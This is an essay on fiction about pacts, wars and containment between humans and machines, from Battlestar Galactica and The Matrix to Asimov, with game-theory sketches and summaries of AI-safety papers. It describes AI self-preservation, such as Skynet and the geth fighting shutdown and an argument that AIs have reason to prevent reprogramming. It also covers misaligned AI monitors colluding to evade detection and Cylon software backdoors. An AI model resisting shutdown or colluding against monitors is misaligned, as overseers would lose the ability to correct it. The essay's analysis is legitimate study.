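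In the 2003 miniseries *Battlestar Galactica*, humans built the Cylons, some of which now have human bodies. Gaius Baltar, a celebrated computer scientist, gives his lover access to the defence ministry's computers in exchange for the affair and her help with the fleet's navigation software. He knows he is breaking the rules, but he thinks she works for a company that wants an edge in bidding for a contract. She is a Cylon, and she leaves backdoors in the software that the Cylons use to shut down the human ships when they attack.

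Afterwards Baltar has to hide what he did. In the episode "Six Degrees of Separation", a woman who looks exactly like his dead lover accuses him in front of the crew and produces a photograph of him at the defence mainframe. The accusation is more or less true, but he is cleared when the photograph turns out to be a fake. The fleet also has Baltar build a test to detect Cylons, and it correctly identifies a pilot, Sharon Valerii, who doesn't know that she is one. He tells her that she is human because he is afraid of what she would do if she knew the truth. She later shoots the fleet's commander.

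The fleet in *Battlestar Galactica* has only one monitor, and he is compromised before he starts. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models how much damage compromised monitors can do, though its monitors are AI systems. In the model, a misaligned AI, one with goals that people don't want it to have, keeps resources that an aligned AI would give to humans. Monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if the expected loss, σq, is less than the share that aligned systems give away. But if the monitors come from the same population, q falls as misaligned systems spread among them. Suppose that fully loyal monitors would catch 80 per cent of offenders and take half of their resources, and that aligned systems give away 20 per cent. Misaligned systems then die out if they make up less than half of the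 population and take over if they make up more.

These stories can be read as expressing a fear of colleagues who secretly answer to someone else. It is unclear how much this fear has to do with machines, since the plot would work nearly as well with Soviet spies or terrorist sleeper cells in place of Cylons. Valerii's situation would be harder to reproduce in a spy story, because she believes she is loyal to the fleet but someone else has programmed her to betray it.

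### The TechnoCore and the Entity

In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), humans are openly allied with the machines but don't know what the machines take in return. The TechnoCore is a society of AIs that broke away from human control centuries ago. It has since helped humans by advising their government and supplying the farcasters, doorways between distant planets that let rich people own houses with rooms on several worlds. The Core secretly runs part of its computing on the brains of people who pass through the farcasters, and it is using them to build a god. Its factions disagree about whether to get rid of humanity.

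Nobody needs threats to enforce this arrangement, because whole planets depend on the farcasters for food and trade. When Meina Gladstone, the head of the human government, discovers that the Core has staged an invasion to trick humans into using a weapon that would kill them too, her only option is to destroy the farcaster network. This cuts the worlds off from one another, and huge numbers of people die. In the later *Endymion* novels (1996 and 1997), the Catholic Church makes a new deal with the Core, which almost everyone believes is dead. The Church can now bring its members back to life using a parasite they wear on their chests, and the Core can again use their brains.

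On one interpretation, Simmons's novels express the fear of depending on a system that has aims of its own. They justify that fear better than most such stories, because the humans benefit for centuries and have no obvious reason to complain. The Core's consciousness also matters little to the plot, since a company that supplied the farcasters and hid their true purpose would have the same power over its customers.

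The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), has human followers. It can fake any voice or image and predict what people are likely to do, but it needs people to act for it physically, so it works through a killer called Gabriel. In return, Gabriel gets its predictions and the status of a chosen messenger. By the second film the Entity also has a cult, whose members have infiltrated governments and armed forces unnoticed because they look like anybody else. One of them attacks the hero, Ethan Hunt, aboard an American submarine.

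Belief in the Entity's foresight unites its followers, but it can also turn them against each other. The Entity predicts that the assassin Paris will betray Gabriel because Hunt has spared her life. Gabriel stabs her because of this prediction, and she then betrays him by rescuing Hunt and telling him what she knows. The prediction may have been correct from the start, or it may have caused the betrayal. Gabriel loses his own place after failing to get the key to the Entity's source code, and in the second film he tries to control the machine he used to serve. The cult expects a better world after a nuclear war, but the Entity's plan is for its own survival in a data vault in South Africa.

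### Cypher's bargain

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep nearly all humans unconscious in a power plant and feed them a simulation of ordinary life. Cypher, the best-known traitor in these stories, belongs to the crew of a rebel ship whose captain, Morpheus, frees people from the simulation. After nine years of cold and bad food, Cypher wants to go back, and over a steak dinner he agrees to betray his friends to the machines in exchange. According to Inverse's *Joe Pantoliano Reflects on Making The Matrix*, an interview with the actor who played Cypher, the studio wanted to cut this scene and the cast fought to keep it.

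The transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)* includes a deal between Cypher, a human rebel, and Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation. Smith asks for the access codes to the computers of Zion, the last free human city. Cypher doesn't have them, so he offers Morpheus, the man who does. In return, the machines will put Cypher's body back in a power plant and his mind back in the simulation, where he wants to be rich and important, "like an actor". He also says, "I don't want to remember nothing." Cypher leads his crew into an ambush, kills one man on the ship and shoots another, then kills two more by unplugging them while they are inside the simulation. He is about to unplug the hero, Neo, when Tank, the wounded man, shoots and kills him, before the machines have given him anything he was promised.

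Cypher faces what economists call a commitment problem. It arises when one party would gain by making a promise now but will have no reason to keep it later, and the other party can see this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through. Cypher has to hand over Morpheus before the agents do their part. Once they have Morpheus, they no longer need Cypher, and he can't take Morpheus back.

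His request to forget makes his position worse. Most people whom a business partner has cheated can at least complain and warn others. If the machines cheat Cypher, he will wake up as a badly paid clerk with a clerk's memories and never know that anyone promised him more. Even if he wakes up rich, he won't know that the machines kept their word. They will have a practical reason to keep it only if

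c < pV,

where c is what keeping the promise costs them, p is the chance that cheating would lose them someone's help in future, and V is what that help is worth. The person most likely to find out that the machines had cheated is Cypher, and he has asked them to make sure that he can't.

Forgetting can make one side of a bargain easier to trust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that showing people a secret is risky because they can't reliably forget at will and may leak what they have learned. With his memories erased, Cypher could never change sides again or tell anyone about the deal, though the machines had little to fear from him anyway.

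Cypher may still not be foolish to trust the machines, because c is tiny. They would gain a body for their power plant, and they can give him money in a simulation without giving up anything. Keeping the bargain might even help them, since the rebels can watch the simulation from their ships, and seeing a former crewmate live as a film star could encourage others to defect. Smith's record is less encouraging, since an agent who can take what he wants by force has little need to bargain honestly. Filmsite's *Greatest Film Scenes* recounts that, earlier in the film, he offers to wipe Neo's criminal record clean in return for help against Morpheus. When Neo refuses, Smith seals his mouth shut and plants a tracking device in his body.

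In research on real AI systems, the machine is usually in Cypher's position. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* makes a case for bargaining with AIs that turn out to have goals of their own, partly because they could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous AIs built later. But humans control so much of what an AI sees and remembers that it could hardly check whether a promise to it was genuine. *Being honest with AIs*, also from Redwood Research, discusses this problem.

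*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests using a human guarantor. The company would sign a contract with a person whom the AI trusts, and that person could sue if the company cheated. Courts already enforce this right, so AIs would not need legal rights first. The AI would still have to trust the guarantor, and it might be talking to someone who was only pretending to be one. A guarantor could have helped Cypher too. He tells his crewmate Trinity about the deal over the phone, but he seems to intend to kill her.

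### Why the pacts usually fail

Caleb and both Baltars each give a machine the one thing it needs, and it then has no further use for them. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a real superintelligence would behave like this, for two reasons. The first is that human honour is an accident of evolution. People who dealt repeatedly with the same neighbours needed a good reputation, and an instinctive dislike of cheating was an easy way for evolution to give them one. A machine with a different history probably wouldn't have that instinct. The second is that people could not punish a machine far stronger than they were. The supplement compares it to the Europeans who broke treaties with Native Americans as soon as the tribes could no longer resist.

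The supplement's argument about power is persuasive if the machine needs nothing more from anyone, which is a strong assumption. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a hostile, acquisitive machine that is stronger than humans and that no court can restrain, and argues that it might still choose trade over theft. The paper draws on studies of human rulers and raiders, which suggest that the strong treat the weak better in some conditions, for example when they have a lasting interest in what the weak produce, or when the weak trade on credit. Someone who is paid before producing the goods has no stock to steal. Cypher instead delivers everything at once, before he is paid.

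*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes the same remedy, repeated dealing, for real AI systems. It argues that present law puts humans and highly capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI's goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it, the company has reason to shut it down or reprogram it, the AI has reason to prevent that, and each side does best by attacking first. A single peace treaty wouldn't help, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that the two sides could make billions of small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each trade would leave both sides a little better off, and both would lose the gains from later trades if they went to war. The scheme works only as long as humans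 have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that to last longer than many people think, because even a machine that is better at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to humans.

Apart from any game-theoretic reason, storytellers also prefer betrayal because it is more dramatic. An audience that knows about a secret pact expects it to fail, and a pact that both sides honoured would make a dull subplot. The number of treacherous machines in fiction is therefore no evidence of how a real one would behave.

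### Mike keeps his side

Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) features a loyal machine. In 2075 the Moon is a penal colony that grows grain for Earth, and a computer runs most of its services for the governing Authority. The computer has become conscious without telling anyone, and only its repairman, Mannie, has noticed. He calls it Mike. Mike is lonely and loves practical jokes. He has just issued a janitor a pay cheque for about ten quadrillion dollars, and he wants someone to explain why some jokes are funny only once.

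Mannie shares the secret with two rebels, the agitator Wyoming Knott and an old professor. Mike calculates that grain exports will exhaust the Moon's resources and cause food riots within about seven years. He puts the chance of a successful revolution at roughly one in seven, and they decide to try. Mike gives them untapped telephone lines, money from the Authority's own accounts and records that only they can open. He also invents a leader for the movement, Adam Selene, with a voice and eventually a face on video, and most of the revolutionaries never learn they are following a computer. In return, Mike gets company and a part in the best game he has ever played.

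Nothing forces Mike to keep this agreement. He runs the air supply and could report the conspirators to the Authority. His deal differs from Cypher's because both sides give a little every day, with no final exchange. The rebels need Mike's help with each new step, and he wants to keep talking with them, which he couldn't do if he cheated them. They also have some hold over him, since Mannie maintains his hardware and could tell the Authority that its computer is conscious. This is close to the repeated trade that Salib and Goldstein describe, except that no court enforces it and Mike also seems to be fond of his friends.

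At the end of Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the Moon wins its independence, but Mike stops answering after Earth's bombardment. The computer still works, and Mannie can't tell whether the person he knew has died or is hiding. The ending is sad because Mannie misses him, but it also means that no one has to decide what to do about Mike now that he has helped to overthrow a government. Heinlein never has to show whether free citizens would tolerate a secret machine that controls their air and has impersonated their leader, or whether Mike would have been content to go back to bookkeeping.

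### Neo's truce

At the end of *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Neo makes an open bargain with the machines. Agent Smith has escaped their control and is copying himself over everyone in the simulation, so he threatens both sides. As the machines attack Zion, Neo travels to their city and offers to stop Smith in exchange for peace. The machines halt their attack while Neo fights Smith, and Zion's defenders see them stop. Neo lets Smith overwrite him, the machines destroy Smith through Neo's body, and they withdraw from Zion.

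Each side needs something that only the other can provide, and each performs part of its side of the deal before the other has finished. Cypher never managed to arrange this. Once Smith is gone, though, the machines could simply resume their attack on the almost beaten city. Openness alone wouldn't stop them, because everyone in Zion would know about the treachery but could do little about it. In the film, the machines keep their promise because of their nature. In dialogue reproduced on IMDb, the Oracle, a program that has helped the rebels, asks the Architect, who designed the simulation, for his word that humans who want to leave will go free. He replies, "What do you think I am? Human?"

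The joke reverses the usual suspicion, since here humans are the ones known for breaking promises. The Architect does doubt that the peace will last, and he turns out to be right in *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), set some sixty years later. Every person who left the simulation took a source of power away from the machines, so the longer they kept the promise, the less energy they had. They ran short and began to fight one another, and by the time of the later film Zion has fallen.

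## Wars of extermination between humans and machines

Neo could arrange a truce because he and the machines each needed something from the other. In an extermination war, the two sides have nothing to trade. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) treats this situation as rare among humans, because even bitter enemies usually share an interest in limiting the damage, which gives them a reason to bargain. He writes that their interests are completely opposed only "in a war of complete extermination".

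Stories about machines often use this rare case. The leaflets in *R.U.R.* order robots to kill all mankind, and the Cylons attack all twelve human colonies at once. Human conquerors tend to want taxes or labour as well as land, so they need some of the conquered alive, whereas most fictional machines don't need people for anything. A war of extermination is also easier to write. If a machine wanted only one country, the writer would have to give it war aims and a foreign policy, and audiences might wonder why it had to be a machine. These reasons don't explain why the war starts, and writers have given machines and their makers very different motives.

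### Skynet and the plug

In *The Terminator* (1984), the soldier Kyle Reese travels back from 2029 to protect Sarah Connor, a waitress whose unborn son will lead the human resistance. He tells her that the defence network's computers "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond, and he doesn't mention any provocation.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator, one of Skynet's humanlike killing machines, explains how the war began. The American military first gave its bombers to computers, which flew them perfectly, and then put Skynet in charge of strategic defence. Skynet went online on 4 August 1997 and became self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panicked and tried to shut it down. Skynet fired its missiles at Russia because it knew that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies in America. It needed no army of its own for this,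 since the two governments had already built the weapons to destroy each other.

In Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow's *Cineplexity*, an American public radio discussion of films about killer AI, Scott Detrow says the lesson of the *Terminator* films is that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you. That fits Reese's version better than the later one, in which humans make the first hostile move.

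The attempt to switch Skynet off excuses only part of what follows. If Skynet had stopped only the people trying to do it, it could have claimed self-defence. Instead it starts a war that kills three billion people, nearly all of whom had no part in the decision. To justify that, Skynet would have to believe that other humans would keep trying to destroy it and that only killing them would stop them.

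Sarah Connor comes close to the same reasoning in *Terminator 2*. She learns that an engineer, Miles Dyson, will design the chip that makes Skynet possible, and she goes to his house to kill him for something he hasn't done yet. She wounds him but can't bring herself to kill him in front of his family. After Dyson sees the evidence, he helps destroy his research and dies doing it.

### The quarians strike first

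*Mass Effect*, a video game trilogy (2007 to 2012) by the Canadian studio BioWare, has a similar shutdown in its backstory. The quarians, a humanlike alien species, built the geth to do their work. Each geth is a program that can move from one robot body to another. A single geth isn't very intelligent, but geth share processing power, so they become more intelligent as their numbers grow. The quarians kept building more, and one day a geth asked its owner whether it had a soul.

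The quarians concluded that their servants, the geth, would soon revolt, and tried to shut them all down. The geth fought back and won. Most of the quarians died, and the survivors and their descendants have lived aboard a fleet of old ships for about three hundred years.

Tali, a quarian engineer who joins the player's crew in the first game, defends the decision by saying that war was coming anyway. The third game lets the player walk through the geth's own records of the period, which show obedient geth under attack and quarians who died for protecting them. Each account comes from only one side, and Tali was born centuries after the event.

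The geth then stopped fighting and let the last quarians escape. A geth called Legion later explains that they couldn't calculate the consequences of destroying an entire species. Skynet and the geth were both responding to people who were trying to switch them off, but only Skynet went on to hunt the survivors. So an attempted shutdown may explain why a war begins, but not, by itself, why it becomes a war of extermination.

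### When it pays to strike first

The quarians might have preferred peace and still had a reason to attack. Schelling examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, that later became a chapter of his book. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to, and so on. Either may shoot first because he fears that the other will shoot in self-defence.

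An invented example shows how little fear it takes. Suppose that a side survives with probability 0.7 if it strikes first, 0.1 if the other side strikes first, and 1 if nobody strikes. Let p be the probability that the other side will attack. A side that waits then survives with probability

0.1p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p.

A side that strikes survives with probability 0.7, while a side that waits survives with probability 1 − 0.9p, where p is the chance that the other side attacks. Striking is therefore better once p exceeds one third. At p = 0.4, waiting gives a 0.64 chance of survival, so a side that wants peace and thinks the other will probably leave it alone is still more likely to survive if it attacks.

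The threshold is low because waiting for an enemy who does attack reduces the chance of survival twice as much as striking an enemy who would have stayed peaceful. The first mistake lowers it from 0.7 to 0.1, and the second from 1 to 0.7. The example also makes attacking look better than it is by assuming that the attacker always strikes first. If both sides decide to strike and each has an even chance of striking first, the threshold rises to one half.

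Schelling found that, for people who calculate, fear does not have to grow at each turn of "he thinks that I think". He gave each side a known probability of attacking without good reason, perhaps through madness or a technical fault. Suppose this probability is 20 per cent for the humans and 40 per cent for the machines. The machines can tolerate a 20 per cent risk, but the humans can't tolerate 40 per cent, so the humans decide to strike. The machines can work this out, so they decide to strike as well, and war is certain. If the machines' probability had been 30 per cent, both sides would have waited, however long they spent thinking about each other's thoughts.

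Nervous people behave differently from calculating players. If fear makes the householder more likely to fire without deciding to, his shaking hand frightens the burglar, whose reaction frightens the householder further, and the danger does build up. The panicking operators in *Terminator 2* seem closer to the nervous people, although Skynet itself calculates.

By the time Skynet acts, the humans are already pulling the plug, so p is 1 and waiting gives it a survival chance of only 0.1. The operators have a harder problem because they know that Skynet controls the missiles but not what it wants. They could reasonably put the risk of an attack above one third. Their worse mistake is accepting the 0.7, which assumes that a first strike has a good chance of working, when reaching for a plug can hardly surprise an opponent that makes decisions in a microsecond.

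The quarians seem to have overestimated both how likely the geth were to attack, if the geth's records are accurate, and their own chances in a war. If a side that struck first had only a 0.3 chance of survival, striking would make sense only if p, the chance of being attacked, were above 0.7/0.9, or about 78 per cent. The quarians had depended on the geth for labour, which should have made them slower to assume that they could beat them.

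### What the example leaves out

The burglar and the householder in the example can't talk. Schelling notes that if they could check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would gain by cheating as long as both risks were below the threshold. Sarah Connor gets further by talking to Dyson than by shooting at him. The quarians also had a chance to talk when a servant asked whether it had a soul, but they treated the question as a symptom.

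Another way to reduce the danger is to make a surprise attack harder. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. In *Terminator 2*, the operators' only plan seems to be to unplug Skynet. Nobody considers giving it the equivalent of a padlock, such as a second key that would prevent one frightened crew from switching it off, though that might well be a bad idea with a machine that already controls nuclear weapons.

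The Skynet example also treats damage as all or nothing. Colossus fired a single missile to get its line to Guardian restored, which was cruel but limited and left people alive to obey it. Skynet could have threatened a similar strike. It controlled enough missiles to make almost any demand, and a government it had destroyed couldn't guarantee its electricity supply.

Finally, each side in the example cares only about its own survival. Suppose that the same probabilities apply to both sides, and that each counts the other's survival as worth w times its own. Striking first is then worth 0.7 + 0.1w, since the victim has a small chance of surviving. Waiting is worth 1 + w − p(0.9 + 0.3w). Striking is better only if

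p > (0.3 + 0.9w) / (0.9 + 0.3w).

If w is 0, the threshold is the original one third. If w is one half, it rises to about 71 per cent, and a side that valued the other's survival as much as its own would never gain by striking first. So a fairly ordinary concern for the enemy's lives does more to prevent the war than a large reduction in fear would. This concern may also distinguish the geth from Skynet. The geth at least hesitated over what it would mean to destroy their makers, while nothing in the first two *Terminator* films suggests that Skynet gives human lives any weight.

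### Humans refuse to share the world

In *The Matrix*, the rebel captain Morpheus admits that nobody knows which side struck first, only that humans darkened the sky. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part animated short directed by Mahiro Maeda for the collection *The Animatrix* (2003), fills in the history and portrays humans unfavorably.

At first, robots do all the work and seem content. One of them, B1-66ER, kills his owner after overhearing that the man plans to scrap him. At his trial he says that he did not want to die. The prosecution wins by arguing that owners may destroy their property, an argument that failed against Data in *Star Trek*. The court condemns B1-66ER and, according to Matrix Wiki, the rest of his kind. Robots and their human supporters protest, and governments respond by destroying robots in huge numbers.

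The survivors leave and found their own country, Zero One, in the desert. They make better products than anyone else, and human economies decline. Human governments agree to blockade the country. Zero One sends ambassadors to the United Nations with a plan for peaceful relations and a request for membership, but the UN refuses to admit it.

The UN then bombs Zero One with nuclear weapons. Heat and radiation do little harm to the machines, which invade one human territory after another. According to Collar's *The Animatrix*, a synopsis of the second part, desperate military leaders launch Operation Dark Storm, filling the air with tiny machines that block out the sun, their enemy's main source of power. The plan also endangers humans, who need sunlight to grow food. The machines turn to human bodies for energy instead. When the last human leaders come to surrender, Zero One's representative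 signs the document and sets off a nuclear bomb in the room.

Until the bombing, the machines meet nearly every hostile act with a milder one. B1-66ER kills, but the robots who come after him leave the country and apply to join the UN. After the bombing they abandon this restraint, but they don't exterminate humanity, because Dark Storm has cut off their solar power and they use human bodies to replace it. Geoff Brumfiel complains in *Cineplexity* that the human power plant makes no thermodynamic sense, and he is right, since a body gives off no more energy than it takes in as food. But the plot needs some reason for people to be alive when *The Matrix* begins.

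The UN's attack is hard to defend as pre-emption, because Zero One shows no sign of preparing to attack. It looks more like a preventive war, in which a declining power attacks because it expects to be weaker later. This reasoning can sound sensible because small risks add up over time. If humans thought that Zero One had a 4 per cent chance of attacking in any one year, they would have no reason to bomb it this year. But the chance of an attack within ten years would be about 33.5 per cent, just above the threshold of one third. Schelling finds a similar effect when two players take turns, because each turn adds another chance for something to go wrong.

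Over a long enough horizon, the argument therefore justifies attacking almost any neighbour, which is a good reason to distrust it. It assumes that the annual risk never falls, although trade and treaties might have lowered it. It also assumes that one attack removes the danger for good. In "The Second Renaissance", the attack creates the danger by starting a war with machines that had been asking for a seat at the UN.

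### Orders and hatred

Fred Saberhagen's berserkers are enormous robot warships left over from a war between two alien species. They attack because their long-dead masters ordered them to destroy everything that lives, not out of fear. In *Without a Thought* (1963), the first story of the series, one of them can reduce a planet's surface to dust and steam in two days. People believe that the decay of radioactive atoms inside it determines its tactics, so that no opponent can predict them.

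A berserker speaks in a voice pieced together from recordings of prisoners. In *Without a Thought*, one offers a pilot called Del Murray a game similar to draughts, to test whether its mind weapon, which takes away the ability to plan, has disabled him. Two human ships must hold it off until a third arrives, so Del has to keep playing after he can no longer think clearly. He prepares a box of coloured beads for each position and trains his pet, an apelike alien dog, to draw a bead and make the move it stands for. After each loss the animal throws away the beads it used, so bad moves gradually disappear until the system plays perfectly. The British researcher Donald Michie had used the same method in the early 1960s to build a matchbox system that learned noughts and crosses.

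The berserker mistakes the boxes for a working mind and delays its attack until the third ship arrives. The berserker is probably mindless too. Saberhagen describes its campaign as an "unconscious war against life", though he also writes that the machine is "in some electrical way conscious" of its damage. His website describes the machines in the collection *Berserker* (1967) as having "self-aware computers". The first story doesn't depend on whether the berserker is conscious, because its order to kill would be just as dangerous either way.

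The berserkers hardly count as rebels, since they are still carrying out an order. In later stories they turn out to have killed their makers too, perhaps because a safeguard failed or because nobody had thought to include one. They reflect the fear of a weapon that outlasts everyone who could call it off. Saberhagen wasn't the first to write about such a weapon, and SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* cites Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948), in which a ship from a long-finished war still follows a program to wipe out organic life. Bargaining can delay such a machine, and berserkers sometimes spare human collaborators while they are useful, but no concession will stop it, which makes this the pure conflict that Schelling considered so unusual.

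Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967) is about a military computer's hatred of humans. During a world war, the computer, called AM, becomes conscious, links itself to its Chinese and Russian counterparts and kills everyone on Earth except five people. When the story begins, AM has been torturing them for 109 years. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes a speech in which AM tells them that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny part of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits would not express a billionth of the hatred it feels.

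AM also gives a reason. Its makers gave it a mind but no way to use it except for war. It is stuck inside the Earth for good, unable to move about or belong anywhere. The Namibian's article *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* points out that AM is suffering too and blames humans for it. AM's motive requires sentience more clearly than that of any other machine in these five wars. Skynet might defend itself without feeling anything, but AM resents its own existence, which it could hardly do without feelings.

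In the invented example, hatred makes w negative. Once a side counts the other's survival as a loss greater than one third of the value of its own survival, the threshold falls below zero. That side will then attack even if it is certain it won't be attacked, so reassuring it is useless. Hatred is a poor motive for complete extermination, though, because the dead can't suffer. AM keeps its last five victims alive and prevents them from killing themselves. At the end Ted, the narrator, sees a chance to free the others by killing them. He and Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM turns him into a soft creature with no mouth so that he can't kill himself. The four deaths nearly exterminate humanity, but they are also the only defeat anyone inflicts on AM.

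### When victory is also extermination

Destroying every enemy machine is demolition if the machines have no minds. Readers of *Without a Thought* are unlikely to mourn the berserker when Del finally presses his red button. If the machines were conscious, the same victory would wipe out a population, and whoever ordered it would have to justify killing those who were no threat.

*Terminator 2* treats a machine's death as a loss only in the case of the Terminator that protects Sarah's son. It comes to understand why people cry, then asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel so that nobody can use its chip to build Skynet. Audiences who cheered when a similar machine died in the first film are supposed to grieve for this one. The film doesn't invite the same sympathy for Skynet, although Skynet is self-aware and humans attack it within minutes of finding out. One can believe both that Skynet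 had a claim not to be destroyed and that humans had every right to destroy it after it killed three billion people.

In some of these stories, it is also hard to count the mach­ine dead. Legion, the geth who joins the player's crew in *Mass Effect 2*, is a single body with 1,183 programs. Destroying the body might kill all of them or, if they have copied themselves elsewhere, none. Legion also asks the player to deal with a hostile faction of geth, either by blowing up their station or by releasing a virus that will make them agree with the other geth. Legion's own programs are almost evenly divided over which to choose. Rewriting the hostile geth leaves them running but removes the beliefs that made them a separate group. Many people would consider doing this to a human population nearly as bad as killing it.

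In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the decision to exterminate is the player's. The quarians have attacked the geth again to win back their home planet. To survive, the geth have accepted help from the Reapers, ancient machines that are wiping out every advanced species in the galaxy. In return, the Reapers control them. The player breaks that control, which leaves the geth almost defenceless while the quarian fleet is still firing. Legion wants to give all geth a version of the Reapers' code that would make each of them a full individual without returning them to Reaper control.

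If the player lets Legion proceed and the quarians keep firing, the geth recover and destroy the whole quarian fleet. Tali watches her people die and throws herself off a cliff. If the player stops Legion, the quarians wipe out the geth. Players who have earned enough trust on both sides in earlier missions can persuade the quarians to cease fire, and then both peoples live. Legion sacrifices itself to distribute the code, and before it dies, Tali answers yes to the old question about a soul. Her ancestors had responded to that question three hundred years earlier with a shutdown order.

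The geth's status makes the choice harder than counting lives. Before the upgrade, most of them are simple programs that are intelligent only in groups. Legion, who has talked, joked and taken risks for the crew over two games, makes it hard to argue that the quarians should come first because they are already persons and the geth are only about to become persons. That argument also repeats the quarians' original mistake of acting before the geth can become something the quarians would have to respect.

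Saving both peoples adds two fleets to the war against the Reapers, so a player who cared only about winning would also prefer peace, and the game doesn't quite test whether players value geth lives for their own sake. The ending removes that military incentive. The intelligence behind the Reapers says they destroy advanced civilizations every fifty thousand years because organic beings always build machines, which would eventually destroy all organic life. This is the preventive argument used against Zero One, applied to a whole galaxy. A player who has made peace between the quarians and the geth has just seen a counterexample to it.

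The player can then end the war and save humanity by destroying the Reapers, but the weapon also exterminates all other synthetic beings, including the allied geth. The other main choices are to take control of the Reapers or to merge organic and synthetic life throughout the galaxy, and both force a change on beings who never agreed to it.

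## Containing, banning and destroying machines

Characters usually exterminate the machines only as a last resort, after trying a less drastic form of containment, such as a rule built into the machine, an off switch or a law. These measures fail in different ways, and in some of the best-known stories the machine isn't trying to rebel.

### Rules inside the robot

Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. The laws are part of the structure of a robot's brain, so it can't decide to ignore them.

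In "Runaround", two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are restarting an abandoned mine on Mercury. The equipment that protects them from the sun will soon fail unless they get selenium, so Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch it from a pool some miles away. When Speedy doesn't come back, the men find him running in a huge circle around the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

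Something near the pool could destroy Speedy, so the closer he gets, the more strongly the Third Law drives him away. The Second Law draws him toward the pool only weakly, because Donovan gave the order casually and didn't mention that two lives depended on it. Even a weak order would normally outweigh the danger, but Speedy was expensive, so his makers had strengthened his drive to protect himself.

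Asimov gives no formula, but some invented numbers show how this produces a circle. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength s. The danger pushes him away with a strength that is zero five miles out and rises steadily to D at the pool itself. At a distance of r miles the push is D(1 − r/5), which equals the pull when

r = 5(1 − s/D).

If s is 4 and D is 10, the order and the danger balance three miles from the pool. Farther out, the order outweighs the danger and Speedy advances. Closer in, the danger outweighs the order and he retreats. Nothing stops him from moving sideways, so he circles the pool. A robot with a normal Third Law, say D = 3, would have walked straight to the pool, and so would Speedy if Donovan had given him an order with a strength of 10.

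The men try to drive Speedy home by putting a potentially damaging chemical in his path, but he only changes his route and settles into a new balance, much as raising D from 10 to 16 would widen the circle to 3.75 miles. Powell then walks out into the deadly heat where Speedy can see him, and the First Law overrides everything else. Later, the men send Speedy to a different pool with a much firmer order, and he returns with the selenium in under an hour.

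As Asimov words them, the laws form a strict ranking, and a robot that followed it couldn't get stuck like this. It would obey the order and perhaps be destroyed. Speedy gets stuck because his brain weighs the laws against each other by strength, and because someone strengthened one of them to protect an investment. Real robots can get stuck in a similar way. If engineers steer a robot by attracting it to its goal and repelling it from obstacles, it can stop where the attraction and repulsion cancel out.

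In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov's robots add a Zeroth Law that outranks the other three: a robot may not harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm. Under this law, a robot can hurt a person if it believes that doing so will benefit humanity. The robot Giskard follows this law when he allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he thinks it will push people to settle the galaxy. He can't be sure he is right, and the strain destroys his brain.

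Giskard struggles because a robot can't see whether humanity will be better off in ten thousand years the way it can see a man about to fall off a ladder. A law that depends on such a guess gives the robot the kind of decision that the original laws kept from it. The same novel also shows how much the laws depend on the definition of "human". Robots on one planet attack human visitors because their owners have taught them that only people with the local accent are human.

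### A rule that works too well

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) perfectly follow their Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They are small, black and very polite, and call themselves humanoids. They arrive in a small town where a man called Underhill sells simpler robots, and put him out of business by offering their services for free.

Then the machines start guarding people. They take over driving and cooking because both can cause injuries, and they fit doors that only they can open. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the machines do. If people resist or stay unhappy, the machines operate on their brains to make them happy.

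The Prime Directive is to obey people and guard them, and guarding takes priority whenever the two conflict. Asimov's First Law likewise puts protection above obedience, forbidding a robot to stand by while someone comes to harm. Asimov's robots mostly step in when a danger is immediate. If they treated every small risk as harm, they couldn't let anyone ride a bicycle, and their world would closely resemble Williamson's town.

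Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids after another of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He was afraid people would turn them into weapons, so he made sure nobody, including himself, could ever change the Prime Directive. By the time he regrets it, the humanoids are spreading to every inhabited planet. He and Underhill try to destroy their central machine from a distance and fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and no longer remembers inventing anything, and Underhill quickly assures them that he is happy too.

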